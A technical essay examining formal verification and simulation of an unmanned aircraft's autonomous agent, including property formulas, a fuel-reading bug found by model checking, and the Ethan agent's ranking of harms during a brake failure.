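The taxi formula in the SPIN version referred to two variables in the model rather than to beliefs, which makes it look more like a statement about the aircraft. However, those variables were also only the control system's own records, and the model contained no aircraft whose position could differ from them. The belief operator in the later version makes this limitation visible.

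Dennis and colleagues want engineers to state their assumptions about the outside world openly instead of burying them in a complicated model. In their method, engineers add these assumptions to the model checker's result as separate logical statements and work out what follows. Webster and colleagues list their assumptions in words beside each property. For the taxi rule, the full argument would look something like this (the symbols are an illustration, and "moving" means taxiing under the aircraft's own power):

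| Step | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|
| moving → B taxying | Tests of the flight control system |
| B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven | Agent Java PathFinder |
| B taxiClearanceGiven → taxiClearanceGiven | Tests of the radio and the software that interprets it |
| moving → taxiClearanceGiven | Follows from the first three steps |

The model checker verifies only the second step. If the radio software mistakes another aircraft's clearance for VEC123's, the third step fails, and VEC123 taxis without permission even though its agent satisfies the property. Human pilots make the same kind of mistake, which is one reason they read instructions back to the controller, but none of the 23 properties requires the Executive to do this.

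The first step can fail because of a bug in the agent itself. Suppose a programmer writes a plan that sends the command to taxi but forgets to add the belief that the aircraft is taxiing. VEC123 would start to move, and the clearance formula would still hold, because the agent would not believe it was taxiing. A better formula would refer to the command. Agent Java PathFinder has an operator, A, for the last action that an agent took, so the property could be (again as an illustration):

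□ (A startTaxiRoute → B taxiClearanceGiven)

This version would catch the forgetful plan.

The tool also has an operator, P, for things that are true in the agent's environment, whatever the agent believes, but none of the 23 properties uses it. P could expose an agent whose beliefs no longer matched its simulated surroundings. It would not have connected the proof to a real airfield, because the environment is another Java program that the researchers have to write. Dennis and colleagues left out beliefs about other agents' beliefs, so the tool cannot express "the aircraft believes that the tower believes it is holding short". This is a drawback for ground operations, where a misunderstanding between pilot and controller can put an aircraft on an occupied runway.

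### Fuel and weather before departure

The fuel property does refer to a command. With shorter names, it is

□ (A startTaxiRoute → B fuelLevel(M))

The agent has a belief about the current fuel level, M, whenever it tells the Planner to put a taxi route into effect. Similar properties cover the start of the cruise and the approach. They match the airmanship requirement that the commander should check the fuel before each of these stages. But M can be any number, including zero, so the formula guarantees only that the agent has checked the fuel level, not that it responds sensibly.

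The weather property comes from a longer rule. If an aircraft can't contact its destination by radio, and the destination is in a control zone, it must not begin a flight there when forecasts show visibility below 10 kilometres or cloud below 1,500 feet at its arrival. In a shortened form ("∨" means "or"), the property is

□ (B atRamp ∧ B noRadioContact ∧ controlZone ∧ (B visibilityLow ∨ B cloudLow) → □ B atRamp)

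The word "low" replaces both numbers, so another part of the system has to compare the forecast with the legal limits, and the proof doesn't cover that comparison.

The formula is also stricter than the rule. Because of the second □, a single bad forecast at the ramp requires the aircraft to stay there forever. An aircraft that waited an hour for the fog to clear and then left would obey the rule but violate the formula. Since the Executive passed, either it never leaves after a bad forecast or the weather never improved in the environment model. A closer translation would forbid the agent to start taxiing while the forecast is bad. Like the current formula, which applies only at the ramp, it would not cover a bad forecast that arrives during taxiing, when a careful pilot would probably stop.

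### "Eventually" can be too late

The clearance formulas use only "always", so they apply at every moment the tool checks. Several other properties depend on "eventually". One airmanship requirement is that the commander pay attention to air traffic control, which becomes

□◇ B polled(atc)

The polling property requires that, whatever has happened so far, the agent will eventually believe it has polled ATC again. It sets no deadline, so polling once a day would be enough. The property requiring the Executive to avoid other aircraft has the same weakness.

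One Rule of the Air requires an aircraft to move clear of the landing area as soon as possible after landing. Webster and colleagues see no obvious way to express "as soon as possible" with the operators "always" and "eventually". They suggest using operators with a time limit, such as ◇≤5s for "within five seconds", and a model checker that supports them, such as Uppaal. But Uppaal works on a separate model, so using it would mean checking that model instead of the program itself.

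### What the 23 properties leave out

The researchers did not claim that their sample of properties was complete. The properties were still useful, and one exposed a fault in how the Executive stored its fuel readings. But most of the sample's detail concerns the aircraft in flight, and some of the biggest risks on the ground are missing.

The Executive polls its detect-and-avoid sensor only during cruise and emergency avoidance, so it gets no information from the sensor about other aircraft before take-off. If the tower mistakenly grants line-up clearance while a vehicle is on the runway, the Executive can enter the runway and still satisfy every clearance property. A pilot could catch the mistake by scanning the runway.

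Another property requires the aircraft to take avoiding action if it comes within 500 feet of a person, vehicle or structure. Aircraft routinely pass closer than that at an airport, so the researchers exempted the ground phases. Their formula exempts waiting at the ramp, both kinds of taxiing, take-off and landing, but not holding short or lining up. As printed, it would require the Executive to respond to an alert during line-up by starting an avoidance manoeuvre designed for flight. This has no effect while the sensor isn't polled on the ground, but it could cause an unexpected problem if someone later decided to poll it there.

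The three clearance formulas don't require the aircraft to move once it has permission, so an Executive that kept the aircraft at the ramp forever would satisfy all of them. None of the 23 formulas limits taxi speed either, so the command that wrecked Global Hawk would not violate any of them.

The properties also don't cover what the Executive should do if the Veh subsystem reports that the brakes have failed. Veh reports on the health of the aircraft, and one property requires the Executive to keep polling it.

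Nor does any property cover a rejected take-off. None of the eleven phases represents one, so the Executive would need a new phase as well as new plans. The following pair of formulas is an illustration of what the requirement might look like, and does not come from the study:

□ (B takeOff ∧ B engineFailed ∧ B canStop → ◇≤1s A rejectTakeOff)

□ (A rejectTakeOff → B canStop)

The first requires the agent to reject the take-off within one second if it believes that an engine has failed during take-off and that it can still stop. The second forbids it from rejecting a take-off when it does not believe it can stop.

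Most of the difficulty is in "canStop", which should be true only if the brakes work and the aircraft is far enough below V1 for braking to begin in time. In the earlier example, where the aircraft gains four knots every second, a two-second delay required a margin of eight knots. If the speed reading could also be half a second old because of polling, the margin grows to ten knots. A model checker could prove both formulas even if the margin were wrongly set to five knots.

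The formulas also work poorly when the brakes fail. "canStop" is then false at any speed, so the second formula forbids the agent from rejecting the take-off, even at 20 knots with an engine out and most of the runway still ahead. Closing the throttle and steering onto the grass might well be the best choice, but a property that allowed it would have to compare the harm each option risks.

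## An error that simulated flights missed and model checking found

Some of the 23 properties failed when Webster and colleagues first checked them. In the failure they describe in detail, the Executive kept an old fuel reading in memory, so it could later hold two readings at once. Simulated flights had not revealed this problem. The simulator did expose a mistake in the model checking, where the environment model overstated by 309 feet how far VEC123 would stay from another aircraft.

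### Two fuel readings at once

The Executive receives its fuel level at three points in a mission: while planning to taxi out, while planning the approach, and while planning to taxi to the ramp after landing. Each answer becomes a belief that records the number of litres, L, and the number of the message, N. The agent passes the level to the Planner, which needs it to work out a route, and should then delete the belief. As a property, this is

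□ (B fuel(L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(L, N))

or, in words: whenever the agent believes a fuel reading, it eventually stops believing it.

A leftover fuel reading is dangerous because any fuel reading can satisfy the guard of a plan that needs one. Suppose the aircraft sets off with 200 litres and has 40 left near its destination, where the next route needs 60. An agent that holds both readings might use the 200-litre one and approve the route.

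On 12 September 2012, Agent JPF ran for 5 minutes 41 seconds, explored 28 new states and reported that the property was false. It returned once to a state it had already visited and never backtracked, which suggests that the first path it tried ended in a loop with the old reading still in memory.

The error message didn't identify the faulty plan, so the researchers reran the tool in a slower "verbose" mode that prints the agent's state at every stage. In the state that caused the error, the agent believed it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination, and that it had 200 litres of fuel. The agent had kept this fuel reading after the mission ended.

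They first checked the plans for approach and landing, because that is where the agent last asks for its fuel level. Those plans were correct, since one requested a reading and another deleted it. They then went through the rest of the program and counted three places where a reading arrived but only two where the agent deleted one. The missing deletion belonged in the taxi planning at the start of the mission.

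(The surviving belief came from the second fuel message, which is odd if the agent failed to delete the first. The paper doesn't explain this. One possibility is that the deleting plans also accept any fuel reading, so an agent with two in memory can delete the wrong one.)

The repair added one instruction, −fuel(L, N), to the plan that requests a route to the destination from the Planner, and the property passed the next day.

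| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a state already seen | 1 | 261 |
| Java instructions | 564 million | 1.69 billion |

The second run took about 21 times as long because it had to check every branch to prove the property, whereas the first could stop at one counterexample. It averaged about 20 seconds per new state, since the tool executes millions of Java instructions between states. Checking all 23 properties at two hours each would take about two days.

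Any change to the agent can break a property that used to hold. Webster and colleagues report re-checking the fuel property after the repair but don't mention re-checking the others. One of the others requires the agent to hold a belief about fuel when it activates the cruise route, and the repaired plan deletes a fuel reading before that point. The fuel belief is written differently in the two properties, so the printed code doesn't show whether the repair affected the second one.

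### Why the simulated flights looked fine

VEC123 always had enough fuel for the scenarios it flew in the simulator, so it could complete the route whichever reading the agent used. Webster and colleagues suggest that the fault might have shown up if the aircraft had reached Sumburgh without enough fuel to approach and land.

The fault was probably not rare. The missing deletion was part of the normal sequence at the ramp, so any simulated flight that began there should have produced a leftover reading. The model checker also found the fault without a fuel shortage, since the agent in the state it printed had 200 litres and a cruise route with a fuel use of 100. The aircraft would have appeared to fly correctly, and the researchers found the fault because they had written down a requirement about the agent's memory.

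A cheaper check might therefore have worked. One could require that the agent never hold two fuel readings at once (this is an illustration, not one of the 23 properties):

□ ¬(B fuel(L, N) ∧ B fuel(M, K)), for any two different messages N and K

A few lines of code in the simulator could have tested this property on every flight, but only if somebody had thought of the rule. The property is also closer to the actual worry than the original one, which an agent could pass even if it held two readings for an hour before deleting the old one.

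### The simulator

The flights took place in the Virtual Engineering Simulation Laboratory (VESL), which the Virtual Engineering Centre developed with BAE Systems. The centre's *Developing evidence for certification* (2020) explains that they wanted the laboratory because developers could not test a new system in the airspace it was meant for. British practice confined unmanned aircraft to airspace closed to other traffic, or to flights below 400 feet within the operator's sight.

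FLIGHTLAB, a commercial flight dynamics program, calculates the aircraft's motion and simulates its flight control system. Cameron and colleagues describe a central software hub that links FLIGHTLAB to the simulated air traffic and to X-Plane. FLIGHTLAB has no map of the UK, so the hub sends the aircraft's position to X-Plane and returns its height above the terrain to FLIGHTLAB. When the tyres touch the ground, FLIGHTLAB can switch on a model of ground contact.

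### 1,129 feet or 820 feet

The second episode took place entirely in the air. VEC123 was cruising straight and level when an intruder aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude and did not give way. When the intruder was 20,000 feet away, a simulated sensor alerted the Executive, which ordered a right turn. Once the intruder had passed, VEC123 turned left to rejoin its route. The researchers wanted to check that the two aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet apart.

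Their usual environment model could not do this because it contained no distances, only messages such as "aircraft approaching". So they recorded the manoeuvre in VESL, noted the aircraft's headings before and after each turn and the time between turns, and used these to write a small Java model that tracked the two aircraft's heading, speed and position at a constant altitude. They also cut the Executive down to the plans needed for avoidance, so the result below is not about the full agent.

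The new property was □ ¬B separationUnsafe, where the agent acquires the belief "separationUnsafe" only if the distance falls below 500 feet. It passed. The researchers then compared the closest distance between the aircraft in their model with the closest distance in the simulator:

| Source | Closest distance | Difference from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| First environment model | 1,129 ft | 309 ft |
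| Environment model with a turn rate | 929 ft | 109 ft |
| VESL flight simulator | 820 ft | – |

In the first model, VEC123 changed heading instantly from 0 to 10.6 degrees. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn would take about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept getting closer. Adding this turn rate to the model removed about two thirds of the discrepancy. The researchers suggest that some of the rest could come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they left out of the model because of project constraints.

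All three distances satisfy the 500-foot rule, so the error didn't change the verdict, but it could have under a stricter limit. Cameron and colleagues had earlier described the manoeuvre as keeping the aircraft 1,000 feet apart, a figure they called arbitrary. Under that limit, the manoeuvre would have passed in the first environment model and failed in the simulated flight.

The corrected model is still too optimistic. Its improvement is weak evidence that it would predict other manoeuvres well, because the researchers took the turn rate from the same simulated flight they compared the model with. The 820-foot figure also comes from a model, FLIGHTLAB, although FLIGHTLAB represents much more of the physics.

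### A thousand sensor ranges

Checking one run of one manoeuvre is much like an ordinary test. Webster and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the model checker examines the property at every step and can print the path to any error. They answered it better by having the tool check 1,001 cases, varying the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (roughly 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart in every case, before and after the correction to the turns.

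Outside the model checker, the line of code that varies the range picks one value at random per run. Covering every value at least once would take about 7,500 runs on average.

The sweep probably stopped too early to help a sensor designer much. In their 2012 paper, Webster and colleagues report that the first model, before they added the turn rate, gave a closest distance of 944 feet at the shortest range and 1,129 feet at the longest. Both are about 5.6% of the range. If that pattern continued, the first model would break the 500-foot rule at a range of about 8,900 feet. If the simulator's distances stayed 309 feet lower, the simulated flights would break the rule at about 14,300 feet, not far below the shortest range tested. These are extrapolations rather than results from the study. Extending the sweep until the property failed, and then simulating flights around that point, would have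 shown how good the sensor needed to be.

### How a more detailed model can cover fewer cases

Webster and colleagues argue that a more realistic environment model can make a proof less reliable.

Their example is a sensor whose one-bit output indicates whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. With a coarse environment model, the checker tries both values, so it examines what the agent does in each case. A detailed model instead calculates the bit from the positions and speeds of simulated aircraft. If none of them ever approaches head-on, the bit never becomes true and the checker never reaches the avoidance plans. It could then report success even if those plans were badly wrong.

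The same thing could happen on the ground. If no vehicle ever strayed onto the runway in a realistic model of airport traffic, the agent's response to an occupied runway would go unchecked.

But a coarse model can't express a rule about 500 feet. Dennis and colleagues find neither coarse nor detailed models entirely satisfactory, since a coarse one may be far from the real system and a detailed one may be too complex to analyse. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail. They also suggest varying more quantities in the detailed models, such as the intruder's speed and starting point, although state explosion limits how much variation a model can include.

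Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, combined simulation with model checking for a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. They simulated individual actions, such as positioning the drone above an object, and used the resulting durations in a PRISM model of the whole mission. The durations had to be whole numbers, so they rounded each one both down and up and included both values in the model. For a mission with three objects and a 15-minute limit, this gave a range of 0.68 to 0.76 for the probability of success.

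Hoffmann and colleagues' model had 116 million states, and checking a property took 5 to 14 minutes. Simulating the same mission 10,000 times took more than two weeks. They had not yet proved that their abstract model matched the simulations, a problem the Liverpool team also faced. VEC123's environment model could have used ranges in a similar way, with the checker trying a band of turn rates instead of one measured value.

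### Checking, simulating and repairing

Webster and colleagues combine the two methods in a cycle. Engineers write the agent, check it against a coarse environment model and fly it in the simulator. They use the recorded flight to build a more detailed environment model, check the agent against that, and compare the model's numbers with the simulator's. If the numbers differ, they correct the environment model, as with the turn rate. If a property fails, they may have to correct the agent, as with the fuel reading. After either correction, they run the checker again.

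When two methods disagree, it isn't always obvious what needs correcting. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied a later version of the cycle to a robot that hands objects to a person, and added experiments with the real robot. They write that a disagreement may come from an inaccurate model, a badly formulated requirement or a fault in one of the tools.

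They began by comparing how often the handover succeeded, because comparing yes/no results can miss important differences between models. In the VEC123 study, for example, the first environment model and the simulator agreed completely on whether the aircraft stayed 500 feet apart, and the mistake was visible only in the distances.

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes a similar framework for autonomous vehicles. It calls for formally defined relationships between the models and requirements used at each stage, so that evidence from one method can properly support evidence from another. In the VEC123 study, the researchers made that connection by hand.

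### The assumption of perfect sensors

Comparing two methods can't expose a mistake that both share. Webster and colleagues assumed that the agent's sensors were always accurate when they checked it. The avoidance flights that Cameron and colleagues describe also used "truth data", so the avoidance function received the exact position and heading of every other aircraft. The sweep shortened the sensor's range, but within that range the sensor never missed an aircraft or misplaced one.

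The team's work with PRISM did allow for sensor errors. Cameron and colleagues report that at an error rate of 0.01%, the agent satisfied the avoidance rule 99.98% of the time, a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000. They planned to add errors to the simulated sensors as well, and to run large numbers of flights on the supercomputers at Daresbury Laboratory. They expected this might require billions of scenarios.

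The fuel result depends on the same assumption. If the gauge were stuck at 200 litres, the repaired agent would still satisfy the property as long as it deleted each wrong reading after using it.

Engineers can also check their assumptions while the system is operating. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposes a monitor that does this. In one example, the proof assumes that a quantity in the environment never exceeds 0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm when the limit rises to 0.25. A monitor on VEC123 could record how far away each aircraft was when the sensor first reported it, and warn the operator if the distance was less than 16,700 feet, the shortest range in the sweep. It would not warn the operator about an aircraft that the sensor never reported.

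## Brake failure during line-up and the choice of what to risk

An unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area where aircraft manoeuvre, to the right. The unmanned aircraft can turn left, turn right or carry on, but each option risks a collision.

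VEC123's agent had no plans for failed brakes and no way to compare one kind of harm with another. Dennis and colleagues created Ethan for situations like this one. Ethan is a programming language that extends Gwendolen, but here the name also refers to the agent written in it. They devised the brake-failure scenario and two in-flight emergencies after talking to a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. In their 2013 account, Ethan turns left, off the runway and towards the lights.

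### When the ordinary plans run out

Ethan doesn't weigh harms as long as one of its ordinary plans is working, because its designers assume that those plans are ethical. During line-up, the ordinary plans check the aircraft's health, ask for a route and then follow it. The last two require the agent to believe that all is well, which it does unless it believes that the brakes have failed completely. Once it believes that, no ordinary plan can continue the line-up. (This rule treats silence as good news, so a failure that no sensor reports changes nothing. Brakes working at half strength would also count as "all well".)

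The agent then sends an external planner its current goal and a list of ethical concerns, which are the outcomes the agent should try to avoid in the present flight phase. The planner returns possible routes and labels each with the concerns it might violate. The agent compares the labels using its ethical policy and takes the least bad route.

Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the policy private rather than send it to the planner and let the planner choose. Privacy might matter if an outside company supplied the planner. This approach also keeps the choice inside the program they wanted to verify.

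For each scenario, they wrote a small stand-in program that returned a fixed set of routes, already labelled, rather than building a general planner. The demonstration therefore tests how Ethan chooses between labelled routes, not whether any software could find those routes, or notice the worker, in the second or two available.

Ethan also records which plans it has tried and does not repeat a plan for the same goal. In one of the flight scenarios, another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course. With no ordinary plan left, Ethan requests more from the planner and turns left. When that also fails, it heads back to base.

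This is less reassuring on a runway, because Ethan requests new routes only after it has used up the old ones. If the left turn failed, it would choose between the remaining two using labels from several seconds earlier, and the worker might since have run clear or to the other side. The printed code also assigns all three escape routes to the goal of completing the mission, which leaving the runway does not achieve. If the code is taken literally, the agent would go left, find its mission still incomplete and try going right. The code is abridged, so the full program may well handle this.

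The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues had earlier designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, which checks a proposed action and blocks it if it breaks a rule. If the brakes failed, a governor that blocked every action with a risk of collision would reject all three routes and the aircraft would keep rolling straight ahead, whereas Ethan can still choose the least bad route.

### How the policy ranks harms

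Dennis and colleagues start with four general concerns, ranked from least to most serious: damaging property, damaging the aircraft, harming animals and harming people.

What counts as harming people depends on where the aircraft is. Moving ten metres to the left might endanger someone on the ground but be harmless in the air. So each flight phase gets its own list of specific outcomes, and each outcome gets a whole number as its rank, with higher numbers for worse harms. For line-up, the ranks in the paper's text are:

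| Outcome to avoid | Rank |
|---|---|
| Damaging the unmanned aircraft | 1 |
| Hitting airport hardware, such as lights | 2 |
| Hitting people | 3 |
| Hitting a manned aircraft | 4 |

This list treats damage to property as more serious than damage to the aircraft, while the general list does the reverse. The difference doesn't affect the choice of route in the brake failure, but it would if one route risked only the aircraft and another only a light.

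The agent also needs a rule for comparing plans that risk several harms each. As printed in 2013, plan A is more ethical than plan B if either of these conditions holds:

1. B risks a harm that outranks every harm B risks.
2. At some rank, A risks fewer harms than B, and for each more serious harm that A risks, B risks exactly one of the same rank.

If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical.

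As printed, condition 1 can never be true, because no harm outranks itself. The second "B" is almost certainly a misprint for "A", so that B loses if its worst harm is more serious than anything A risks. The misprint has no effect, because whenever the corrected condition 1 holds, A risks nothing at or above the rank of B's worst harm, so condition 2 holds too.

"Exactly one" in condition 2 causes more trouble, because it can make each of two plans more ethical than the other. Suppose A risks two harms of rank 4, while B risks one of rank 4 and one of rank 3. B is more ethical at rank 4 because it risks fewer harms there. But A is more ethical at rank 3, because each of its two rank 4 harms has exactly one counterpart in B (the same one). This can't happen with the line-up list, where every outcome has a different rank, but it could easily happen with a longer list.

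The intention is clear enough, and *Formal Raising* (2026), a recent method for building ethical rules into AI systems, defines the same kind of comparison more cleanly. Let V(a) be the number of harms that action a risks at a given rank. Then

a is better than b if V(a) < V(b) at the highest rank where V(a) ≠ V(b)

The comparison starts with the worst kind of harm and moves down the ranking until the two actions differ. The action with fewer harms at that rank is preferred, regardless of any lower-ranked harms.

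The low-fuel scenario in the 2013 paper shows why the agent may have to compare more than the worst harm each option risks. An aircraft that can't find a safe landing site has three options. A field with people in it risks harms of ranks 5 and 2, a field with power lines risks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an empty public road risks 4 and 2. The agent rules out the field with people because only that option risks a rank 5 harm. The other two both risk a rank 4 harm, but the field with power lines also risks a rank 3 harm, so the aircraft lands on the road.

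*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a later set of slides by Dennis, gives a slightly different rule. It ignores the harms that both plans share and compares the worst of the rest. If those are equally bad, it chooses the plan with fewer harms in total. This gives the same answers for the brakes and the fuel, but it could give a different one if two plans risked different harms of the same top rank. For example, the first plan might also risk a second serious harm, and the second plan two trivial ones. The slides' rule would choose the first plan because it risks fewer harms, whereas comparing the harms in order from the most serious down would choose the second. Anyone building on Ethan would have to choose between these rules.

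### Left, right or straight on

The stand-in planner returns these three routes when the brakes fail:

| Route | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The unmanned aircraft and the runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | The unmanned aircraft and a person | 1, 3 |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft | 4 |

At rank 4, going straight on would cause one harm and the turns none, so the aircraft rules out going straight on. At rank 3, turning right would cause one harm and turning left none. The aircraft therefore turns left, which is surely what most people would want.

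The abridged program that Dennis and colleagues print for this scenario contains a different policy:

| Outcome to avoid | Rank in the text | Rank in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging the unmanned aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Hitting airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Hitting people | 3 | 2 |
| Hitting a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With these ranks and the same rule, turning left risks harms of ranks 4 and 3, turning right risks 4 and 2, and going straight risks only 1. Because both turns risk a rank 4 harm, the agent would drive on towards the manned aircraft to avoid damaging itself. Turning right into the worker would be its second choice, and turning left its last.

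In the program for the head-on encounter, printed next to this one, a higher number must mean a worse harm. That program rates hitting another aircraft 4 and breaking the turn-right rule 2, and Ethan chose the left turn first. This makes it hard to defend the brake-failure program by supposing that it uses 1 for the worst harm, as in "number one priority".

Both the paper and Dennis's slides report that the aircraft with failed brakes turns left. The most likely explanation is an error in the printed listing, and there is no reason to think that the researchers' agent ever drove into anything. But the mistake is easy to make and would be dangerous in a real aircraft. Changing four digits completely reverses the agent's behaviour while every plan, guard and comparison stays the same. A single simulated run of the scenario would expose the mistake, but a proof that the agent obeys its policy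 wouldn't, because an agent with the reversed ranks would still obey them.

### A one-in-a-million collision

Dennis and colleagues say that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. This hardly matters for the three routes above, but it matters a great deal if the left turn isn't available.

Suppose a parked truck blocks the left side. Turning right has a 50% chance of killing the worker. The manned aircraft has almost finished crossing, so going straight on has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it and killing the 100 people on board. On average, turning right would kill 0.5 people and going straight on would kill 0.0001. Ethan would turn right, because the labels are still {1, 3} and {4}.

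Speed is left out in the same way. Suppose the engine is shut down and rolling resistance alone slows the aircraft by 0.2 metres per second every second. The aircraft would coast for about 17 metres from 5 knots and about 240 metres from 19 knots. If the crossing aircraft is 100 metres away, going straight on is harmless in the first case and possibly fatal in the second. A planner that knew the speed could omit the label at 5 knots, but Ethan does not use the speed.

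The number of people doesn't count either, so risking a collision with one worker or with a crowd of twenty is a single violation of "do not collide with people". However, the number of violations depends on how an engineer divides the concerns into list entries. If an engineer replaced "airport hardware" with separate entries for lights and signs, both at rank 2, a route that risked one of each would go from one violation to two without becoming more dangerous.

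The planner still has to use probability to decide which risks are large enough to label. At an airport there is a tiny chance of meeting a person almost anywhere. If the planner labelled every such chance, both turns would carry a rank 3 harm, and the policy could no longer distinguish the verge with a worker on it from the one that is almost certainly empty. If it labelled only risks above 1%, the policy would ignore a 0.9% chance of killing someone. The ranking contains no numbers itself, but it depends on numbers in the planner that nobody has verified.

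Later work puts the probabilities back into the decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestion to judge a choice by imagining each way it could turn out and looking back. In the version that *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes, a bad outcome counts against an action if another action could foreseeably have avoided it, unless that other action was more likely to violate the moral theory in use. The program picks an action that would deserve no criticism afterwards or, if there is none, the one least likely to deserve it.

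For the blocked runway, suppose the theory simply forbids killing people. The program would then go straight on. If the aircraft turned right and hit the worker, one could say afterwards that going straight on would have been far safer. Nobody could say that about turning right if the aircraft went straight on and, by an unlikely chance, hit the manned aircraft. To choose this way, the program would need the probability of each collision, which a system on board would have to estimate while the aircraft was rolling.

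*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is more optimistic about strict moral rankings. It accepts that they are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain, but considers this manageable if surrounding systems can bring the machine to a safe state. For an aircraft, that could mean handing control to a qualified pilot. If an aircraft has nobody on board, no brakes and traffic ahead, the closest thing to a safe state is probably the grass on the left, and it would have to use the ranking to choose that option.

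### A manned aircraft above a person on foot

The general policy has one concern about harming people. The line-up policy splits it in two and ranks hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person. The 2013 paper gives no reason for this ranking. Presumably an aircraft carries more people and a collision could start a fire, while somebody on foot may be able to jump out of the way.

Those are good reasons on average, but a fixed rank applies them to every case. If the crossing aircraft were a two-seater and there were ten workers instead of one, Ethan would still steer towards the workers when the left side was blocked. It would do the same to avoid an empty aircraft under tow if the planner labelled it "manned".

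Dennis and Fisher (2018), two of Ethan's designers, accept most of this objection in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They note that Ethan treats people and aircraft as distinct concerns although both are clearly about safety. They write that researchers lack a good understanding of what should count as a single concern, whether concerns form a hierarchy, and how far each one needs a record of the harm's severity and uncertainty.

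Part of the problem could be fixed while keeping the ranks. The list could have one concern for "risking one to three lives" and another for "risking more than three", whether the people are on foot or aboard an aircraft. The planner would then have to count people as well as recognise an aircraft, which is harder to do with a camera than it may seem.

### Trusting the labels

In the 2016 journal version, Dennis and colleagues write that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The planner supplies its beliefs about harm, and the published example contains a doubtful label.

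There are lights on both sides of the runway, and the planner lists them as a risk of turning left. It doesn't list them for turning right. With the worker in view, this is harmless, because turning right loses at rank 3 anyway. But suppose the planner fails to see the worker:

| | Turn left | Turn right | Ethan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels as printed, worker seen | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | Left |
| Labels as printed, worker missed | 1, 2 | 1 | **Right** |
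| Lights added on the right, worker missed | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Tie |

In the second row, the aircraft turns towards the worker to avoid the lights on the left. This outcome requires two errors, and the one about the lights seems too trivial to worry about. Correcting the lights error still leaves a tie that the ranking cannot break.

The planner also limits what the agent can choose. All three routes are directions to steer in, and none includes shutting down the engine or warning the crossing aircraft by radio, which a human pilot would probably try while steering left. Ethan picks the least bad option on the list, so it can't choose a better one that the planner left out.

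Dennis and Fisher suggest a different division of work. Several "evidential reasoners" would each assess one kind of harm, such as danger to people or loss of privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" would decide between the options. The evidence could include how certain and how severe a harm is, who would suffer it and how many. Engineers could verify the arbiter separately from the programs that supply its evidence. Dennis and Fisher say their proposal solves none of the problems they list. Dennis's slides still list risk and uncertainty as questions for the future, along with how a system gets the information it needs to start reasoning ethically.

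### Why keep the ranking so simple?

The most obvious alternative is to give each harm a weight, multiply that weight by the harm's probability, and choose the action with the lowest total. Dennis and Fisher describe robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that do something similar. The robots simulate the possible actions, score each for danger to humans, danger to the robot and progress towards its goal, and combine the scores in a weighted sum.

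Dennis and Fisher doubt that a single function can capture human well-being, and think that more elaborate optimisation would make a system's choices harder to explain and verify. They cite another robot whose ethical principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, even though the case study was fairly simple. A weighted sum would also require someone to decide how many runway lights are worth one life. With a ranking, an investigator can read four lines to see why the aircraft turned left, and the agent will never sacrifice a person to save runway lights, however many there are.

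This argument seems right for a first prototype meant to help with certification. It is a weaker case for using strict ranks in an aircraft, because the blocked-runway example shows that they can lead to choices that are easy to explain but very bad. A compromise might keep the ranks but have the planner divide each harm into likely and unlikely, so that a likely collision with a person outranks a very unlikely one with an aircraft. The list would be longer but still short enough to read.

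More fundamentally, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, doubt that ethical considerations in real situations fit on a single scale. Ranking rules by priority can settle a conflict between norms, such as two speed limits that apply to the same road, but in their view it can't resolve a true dilemma, where every option overrides some moral principle.

The agent built by Dennis and colleagues chooses its actions, but people outside the system write its ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher add that without an agreed theory of morality, this kind of ethical reasoning can at best be right most of the time. An aircraft without brakes will keep moving whether or not philosophers have resolved the dilemma, so a policy that regulators have read and debated is better than none.

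Some people in the industry object to treating this as a choice of what to risk. Luuk van Dijk, founder of the aviation software company Daedalean, told Flying magazine that no system should have to choose "every time it lands, who to kill". Ethan largely avoids this objection by using its ranking only in emergencies. Still, van Dijk's point suggests that most of the effort should go into preventing such choices. If the brakes were tested before the hold-short line, many of these dilemmas would become delayed departures.

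Dennis and colleagues also assume that the aircraft is always in exactly one flight phase and that its designers knew every phase in advance. They accept that overlapping phases would cause problems. If one phase's list ranks hitting lights and the other's ranks hitting vehicles, the agent cannot determine which is worse. This is a practical worry because the end of line-up is close to the start of the take-off roll. For unfamiliar surroundings, they suggest that a local computer could send the aircraft information about which outcomes count as harm there.

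### NASA's "moral compass"

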